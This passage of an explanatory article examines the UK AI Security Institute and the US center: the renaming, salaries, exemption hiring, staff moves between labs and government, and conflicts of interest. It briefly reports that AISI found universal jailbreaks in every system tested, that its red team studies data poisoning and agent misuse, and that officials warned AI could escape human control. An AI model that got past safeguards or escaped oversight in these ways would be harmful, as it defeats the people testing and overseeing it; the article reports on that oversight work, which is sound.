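Supporters of the "security" label can argue that almost every politician wants to support security, while "safety" had become associated with regulation and, for some American conservatives, with censorship. They can also argue that staff give up very little if the new name lets them keep studying dangerous models, with more money and access to classified knowledge.

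Critics reply that words shape budgets and recruitment. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who was "deeply concerned" that the British government had cut bias from the institute's scope and feared this would leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. The fact-checking charity Full Fact also objected, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). People worried about loss of control had reason to feel unwelcome too. In the speech that introduced the new name, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists".

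In the British case, critics were right about bias but wrong about loss of control. Within three months the institute had published an agenda that included alignment and control, and less than two years after Kyle's speech its directors were warning the Prime Minister that AI could escape human control. Geoffrey Irving, whose main interest is alignment, stayed on as chief scientist for more than a year after the change. But nobody has counted the researchers who never applied, and those who study discrimination had the most reason not to.

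It is much harder to tell whether the new name protected the institute. AISI survived its most dangerous moment, the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, while it was still called the Safety Institute. Its alignment budget grew after the renaming, but models also became far more capable in that time, which is enough to explain the growth. The new name also didn't help in September 2026, when American officials cited security as their reason for keeping new models from the British institute.

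American evidence for protection is weaker still. The House committee voted unanimously for a center with "Security" in its name, but it also approved most of the other technology bills that day unanimously, including one on sharing data and computing resources with AI researchers. The administration's treatment of the center also suggests a drawback that supporters of the label tend to overlook. Once a government regards dangerous model abilities as a security matter, its security agencies have a claim to the work and a reason to keep the results secret. The pause in the center's public reports in June 2026 is an example. Secrecy isn't inevitable, since AISI has close ties to the British security agencies and still publishes a great deal, but it depends on who decides what to publish.

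The security label has probably done little harm to alignment research in Britain and little measurable good. The change in the US was larger, but it came from a new administration rewriting the institute's mandate and would have happened whatever the institute was called.

### What to check instead of the name

Archived versions of an institute's mission statement are a better guide to what has changed than its current name. An applicant can compare two versions in a few minutes using a web archive. The US center's mission statement changed a lot in June 2025 and has barely changed since.

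It is worth sorting an institute's last ten or so publications by subject and by whose models they cover, because an institute may list a risk on its website for years without publishing about it. Dates matter too, since a run of papers on one subject may all come from a team that has since left.

Vacancies and grants show changes earlier than papers do. In July 2025, AISI was advertising for someone to lead its criminal misuse work, well before that team had much to publish. If an institute describes alignment as a priority but has advertised no alignment post for a year, its job advertisements are better evidence of its priorities than its description.

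An applicant can make the remaining checks by asking the head of the team which projects have stopped since the last renaming and whether the institute has declined to release any finished studies. An applicant who works on AI deception could also ask what the institute would do with a worrying result from an artificial experiment, since officials might not accept it as evidence of a "demonstrable" risk.

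The same questions work at a lab. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a clear name, but it lasted only ten months. A lab's "alignment" group may spend most of its time making a chatbot pleasant to use, while people with "security" in their job titles work on stopping a model from escaping. Asking two or three members of a team what they did last month will usually show what the team works on.

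## Recruitment from the labs and back

An institute depends on people who could earn far more at a frontier lab. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its technical staff, according to *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed on 30 September 2026. It is harder to tell how many, because AISI's *About* page gives a total of more than 100 technical staff with no breakdown by former employer or length of stay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. But they link to an account by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that has no figures either.

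### Pay

Most of the research roles AISI was advertising in September paid between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, across five levels. Each salary consists of a civil service base and a technical allowance. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is nearly as large. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so at that level it comes to about £21,600 a year.

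Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an undated and apparently older advertisement, lists a base salary of £35,720 for the lowest level instead of £39,850, but the same total of £65,000 to £75,000. AISI therefore seems to have raised the base and cut the allowance, which would have improved pensions and left take-home pay about the same.

The government offers the AI Security Institute's scientific leader a higher salary than its director. In June 2026, the institute's *Chief Research Officer* listed a salary of £230,000 to £240,000, with pension contributions on all of it. Its *Director AISI* lists £100,000 to £162,500 for the director, who leads the institute alongside the chief research officer. Few civil service bodies offer a scientist so much more than the head of the organisation, and competition from labs is the obvious explanation.

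| Post | Salary | Shares | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI research scientist or engineer | £65,000–£145,000 | None | September 2026 |
| AISI chief research officer | £230,000–£240,000 | None | June 2026 |
| AISI director | £100,000–£162,500 | None | June 2026 |
| US center, ordinary federal post | At most $195,200 | None | 2025 |
| Anthropic safety researcher, San Francisco | About $300,000 or more | Extra | 2025 |
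| OpenAI head of preparedness | $555,000 | Extra | December 2025 |

The American government figure is the legal ceiling on most federal salaries, and many posts pay much less. OpenAI's head of preparedness leads its work on catastrophic risks, so that job is closer to that of AISI's chief research officer than to an ordinary research post. The lab figures are about a year old, and labs probably pay more now.

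At $1.33 to the pound, $300,000 is about £225,000, so someone at AISI's top research level gives up about £80,000 a year in salary. The gap is proportionally wider for junior staff, whose £65,000 is less than a third of the lab salary, though many of them could not yet get the lab job.

Shares can matter more than salary. If a lab would have given the senior researcher shares worth $250,000 a year (an invented figure), two years at AISI would cost them about £540,000 in forgone pay before tax, 70% of it in shares. The loss still matters for researchers who would have donated the money, because it is roughly the size of an average grant from the Alignment Project.

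### Hiring outside the normal rules

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, which takes time. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), however, the people AISI wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, though that seems optimistic even for a lab.

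AISI raised the problem with the Commission in 2024. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's department argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the technical skills elsewhere in government.

The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals". It agreed in advance on a type of job and a selection method, and AISI could then hire a small number of people on those terms. AISI had to hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on how it used the approvals. After AISI improved its processes and reporting, the Commission raised the number of exceptions the department could use. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

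Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, insists that this did not mean lowering standards. But an exemption from open competition makes it easier for managers to hire people they already know, which is a risk in a field as small as AI safety. The Commission tries to limit this risk by publishing the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

The Civil Service Commission's (2025) list of appointments by exception from April to September 2025 includes AISI's heads of testing and alignment. Vicky Langstone, the head of testing, received a 24-month temporary appointment. The list cannot be used to count AISI's recruits, because it omits other kinds of appointments, people whose names are confidential, and people who declined the job.

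Someone on a 24-month appointment normally has to win an open competition or get further approval to stay longer. In its *Cyber Security researcher* advertisement, AISI asked applicants to be available for at least 24 months. For a recruit hired by exception, two years may therefore be both the shortest stay AISI wants and the longest the approval allows. This suits someone on leave from an academic career, but it also means that experienced testers regularly return to the job market, where labs are among their most likely employers.

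### Where people have gone

| Person | Earlier work | Work at an institute | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then DeepMind | AISI research director, then chief scientist | Co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | AISI chief technology officer | AISI vice-chair; part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety at the US center | Adviser to the US center; OpenAI Foundation board |
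| Elizabeth Kelly | White House | First director of the US center | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | AISI interim director | Returned to GCHQ |
| Tom Reed | | Pre-deployment testing at AISI | Podcast host at 80,000 Hours |

Neither of AISI's two best-known recruits from the labs has returned to a lab. Leung led OpenAI's governance team before joining the British government, and now advises the government while holding the Stanford fellowship, according to the Cabinet Office.

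Irving told 80,000 Hours about Resolution, the organisation he has since co-founded to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Its founding team includes researchers from AISI's alignment team, so the institute lost more than Irving himself. Resolution has a $160m grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Irving says it can pay people well. AISI therefore has to compete for alignment researchers with non-profits as well as labs, and a non-profit can offer independence from companies without limiting researchers to civil service pay or requiring security clearance.

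Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He joined the American institute from there in 2024, three years after leaving OpenAI. He gave up a place on the body that oversees Anthropic when he joined the institute, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

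In September 2026 Christiano became a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Financial News reported that he had left the US center but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. The foundation describes him as a current senior adviser at the center. Its description is probably right, since it also sets out what he may not do there.

Collin Burns lost the director's job at the center, reportedly over past ties to Anthropic, but it is unclear whether he then left government. Mitchell (2026) first reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns would leave the center, then withdrew that claim.

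Most of the prominent people who recently moved from government to labs worked on policy. Kelly ran an institute but did not test models. Financial News lists Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July, and Matt Clifford, who joined Anthropic in September after chairing Britain's advanced research agency. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as Prime Minister, advises Anthropic.

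These names are a poor guide to what happens to ordinary researchers, because newspapers rarely report that a tester in their twenties has taken a job at OpenAI. Yet people early in their careers are the most likely to need such a job. Some people leave technical work altogether, as Reed did in going from AISI to a think tank and then to podcasting.

### Why they moved

People who choose an institute tend to cite its mission, its independence from companies or its influence on government. Which reason they give matters because a non-profit can also offer the first two.

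Irving has given the fullest first-hand account, which includes all three. On the mission, he writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he had never worked anywhere "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously" and trying to improve the world. This is partly a comment on his previous employers, OpenAI and DeepMind, which both had a stated mission of making advanced AI beneficial.

In 2024 Irving argued for independence because companies were under constant market pressure to put speed before caution, though he wrote that most people at labs meant well. Two years later he added intellectual reasons, telling 80,000 Hours that labs now say they want to do theoretical alignment research but still don't, for cultural and historical reasons. He also doubts that good behaviour learned in training will carry over to systems smarter than people, as the labs hope, and says he was already disagreeing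 with Dario Amodei about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019.

Influence on government is the strongest reason to choose a state institute. In Irving's first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. He also sat in the delegation. A researcher at a non-profit could have sent comments on a draft but probably would not have had a seat. Irving says much of AISI's influence is invisible to outsiders, which may well be true but is impossible to check.

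Irving now writes that some of AISI's work is good because the institute is part of the government, and some because it is an independent research organisation with talented staff. His move to a non-profit fits that distinction.

Leung and Christiano have said less publicly about why they went into government. In the Commission's account, Leung talks about competing for "globally sought-after talent". Christiano said on joining the OpenAI board that alignment remained difficult and that he was excited to help. Much of the first-hand evidence therefore comes from Irving, who was recruiting for AISI both times he wrote about it.

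### Practical obstacles

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. It applies the stricter civil service nationality rules to its other posts.

Clearance is harder to get than a visa. A Counter Terrorist Check or Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the highest of the three levels, usually requires ten. Not every post needs vetting, but AISI said in its September advertisement that it strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check. An American who left a San Francisco lab for a 24-month appointment would meet the usual two-year requirement only when the job ended.

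Security vetting rules out most foreign applicants for some posts. In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised a *Research Scientist* post on chemical and biological risks that was open only to people who could pass Developed Vetting, which largely means British nationals. A leading foreign specialist in how models might help someone make a pathogen could therefore be ineligible to study the question at AISI, while a lab could hire them if it could get them a visa.

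AISI's researchers can work in London or in government offices in six other British cities. They can work from abroad only occasionally, which makes the institute a poor fit for anyone with a family in California and is why Irving left.

The US center's location is more convenient for lab researchers. It has offices in downtown San Francisco as well as Washington, according to *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026), so a lab researcher could join without moving. But federal agencies rarely employ noncitizens, and many researchers at American labs are foreign, though guest researcher arrangements may help some of them. The cap on technical experts in Obernolte's bill could also limit the number of jobs.

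Owning shares in a lab creates a conflict of interest in either country. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in official business that affects their own financial interests. The exemption for shareholdings of up to $15,000 covers only publicly traded shares, so a former lab employee with private shares would have to sell them or avoid work that affects the company. Selling can be difficult because private companies often restrict when staff can sell and to whom. Employees who must sell can apply to postpone the capital gains tax if they move the money into approved investments, such as government bonds.

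British civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their work. Since Bloom says AISI staff can't have significant conflicts, a recruit should expect to sell a large holding in any lab the institute tests. Selling before a big rise in the share price could easily cost the recruit more than two years on a lower salary would.

Leaving an institute can also bring restrictions. British officials may need approval for a new job for up to two years after they leave, and the government can ask them to delay starting or to avoid lobbying. Former American officials can join a company they dealt with, but the law permanently bars them from representing it to the government on specific matters they personally handled. Anyone planning to join a lab later should get the exact terms in writing before accepting an institute job.

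### Will former lab staff go easy on the labs?

A tester who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to judge its model leniently. The tester might choose a milder word in the summary, skip an expensive follow-up test or accept the company's explanation for an odd result. These choices are more likely than outright dishonesty, and readers of the published report would not notice them.

Staff who don't plan to return to a lab may still think like their former colleagues. Irving, one of the field's most experienced researchers, now says "AI lab blinders" led him to underrate outside research. Others may also need time to recognise this bias, and some may carry over a lab's assumptions about which risks are realistic.

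Evidence from other public bodies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. In a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Lawyers who went on to private law firms had tended to enforce the rules more aggressively, apparently because winning cases showed their skill.

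Researchers who attack safeguards are more like the lawyers. A lab wants to hire the person who broke its filters in six hours, so an ambitious tester has good reason to try hard and publish. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, which is consistent with this. The objection is stronger for people who assess a company's overall risks or advise ministers on regulation, because a lab has less reason to reward a harsh verdict.

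Defenders of the present system reply that nobody else has the skills. This is largely true. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* acknowledges that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in AI. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which questions to ask and which answers are evasive. An institute without such people would depend more on what labs chose to tell it, and that dependence would also make it lenient toward them.

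The reply is too strong if it means every expert must come straight from a lab. Christiano had left OpenAI three years earlier. Yarin Gal, a former research director at AISI, is an Oxford professor, and non-profits such as METR train skilled evaluators. An institute needs some people with recent lab experience, but it doesn't have to put them in charge of judging their former employer.

Recusal is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, as in Christiano's case. The US Department of Commerce hired him to design and conduct tests of frontier models. As an OpenAI Foundation director, he must now recuse himself from all model evaluations and from everything else at the center that concerns OpenAI. This deals properly with the conflict, but it keeps one of the center's best experts from the work he joined to do.

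A paid waiting period might cost less. If, to use invented numbers, ten people a year left AISI for labs and the government paid each of them at £105,000 a year for a six-month wait, the bill would be £525,000, less than 1% of the institute's budget. The wait should apply only to labs whose models the person had recently judged, because a general ban would discourage the people AISI most needs from joining. Rules about lab ties also need clear limits, or a government could use them against staff from a company it dislikes, as the White House reportedly did with Burns.

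Safety staff at labs have a worse conflict of interest than those at government institutes, because no civil service code requires them to declare or sell their shares in the company whose products they assess.

### What it does for a research career

Senior people seem to do well after leaving an institute. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's boards, gave Christiano's government experience as one reason for his appointment. Christiano now sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, so he has more say over the company's decisions than most of its researchers. Irving later founded an organisation with more money than most university departments. But both were famous in the field before they joined a government, so their success shows only that working there did no lasting harm to their careers.

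Moving from a lab to an institute can change the kind of work a researcher does. When Irving started, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end, about 80% of it went to teams across the institute. This is good preparation for running a research organisation, but it might frustrate someone who wants to become the leading expert on one difficult problem.

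Irving says there are few better places than AISI for people early in their careers to combine public service with advanced safety research. This is plausible for people who attack or evaluate models. AISI's red team has published on automated jailbreaks, data poisoning and the misuse of agents, so its members can leave with papers that any lab's safety team would recognise. Staff at the US center leave with less to show, because they can't share their unpublished work on American models with future employers.

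Anyone who wants to run large training experiments risks falling behind at either institute. In two years, labs can replace their models several times and change how they train them.

Better evidence should be available after April 2027, when the 24-month appointments that AISI made in April 2025 end. The Commission has already published some of the appointees' names, so anyone considering a similar job will be able to find out whether those people stayed, joined a lab or went elsewhere.
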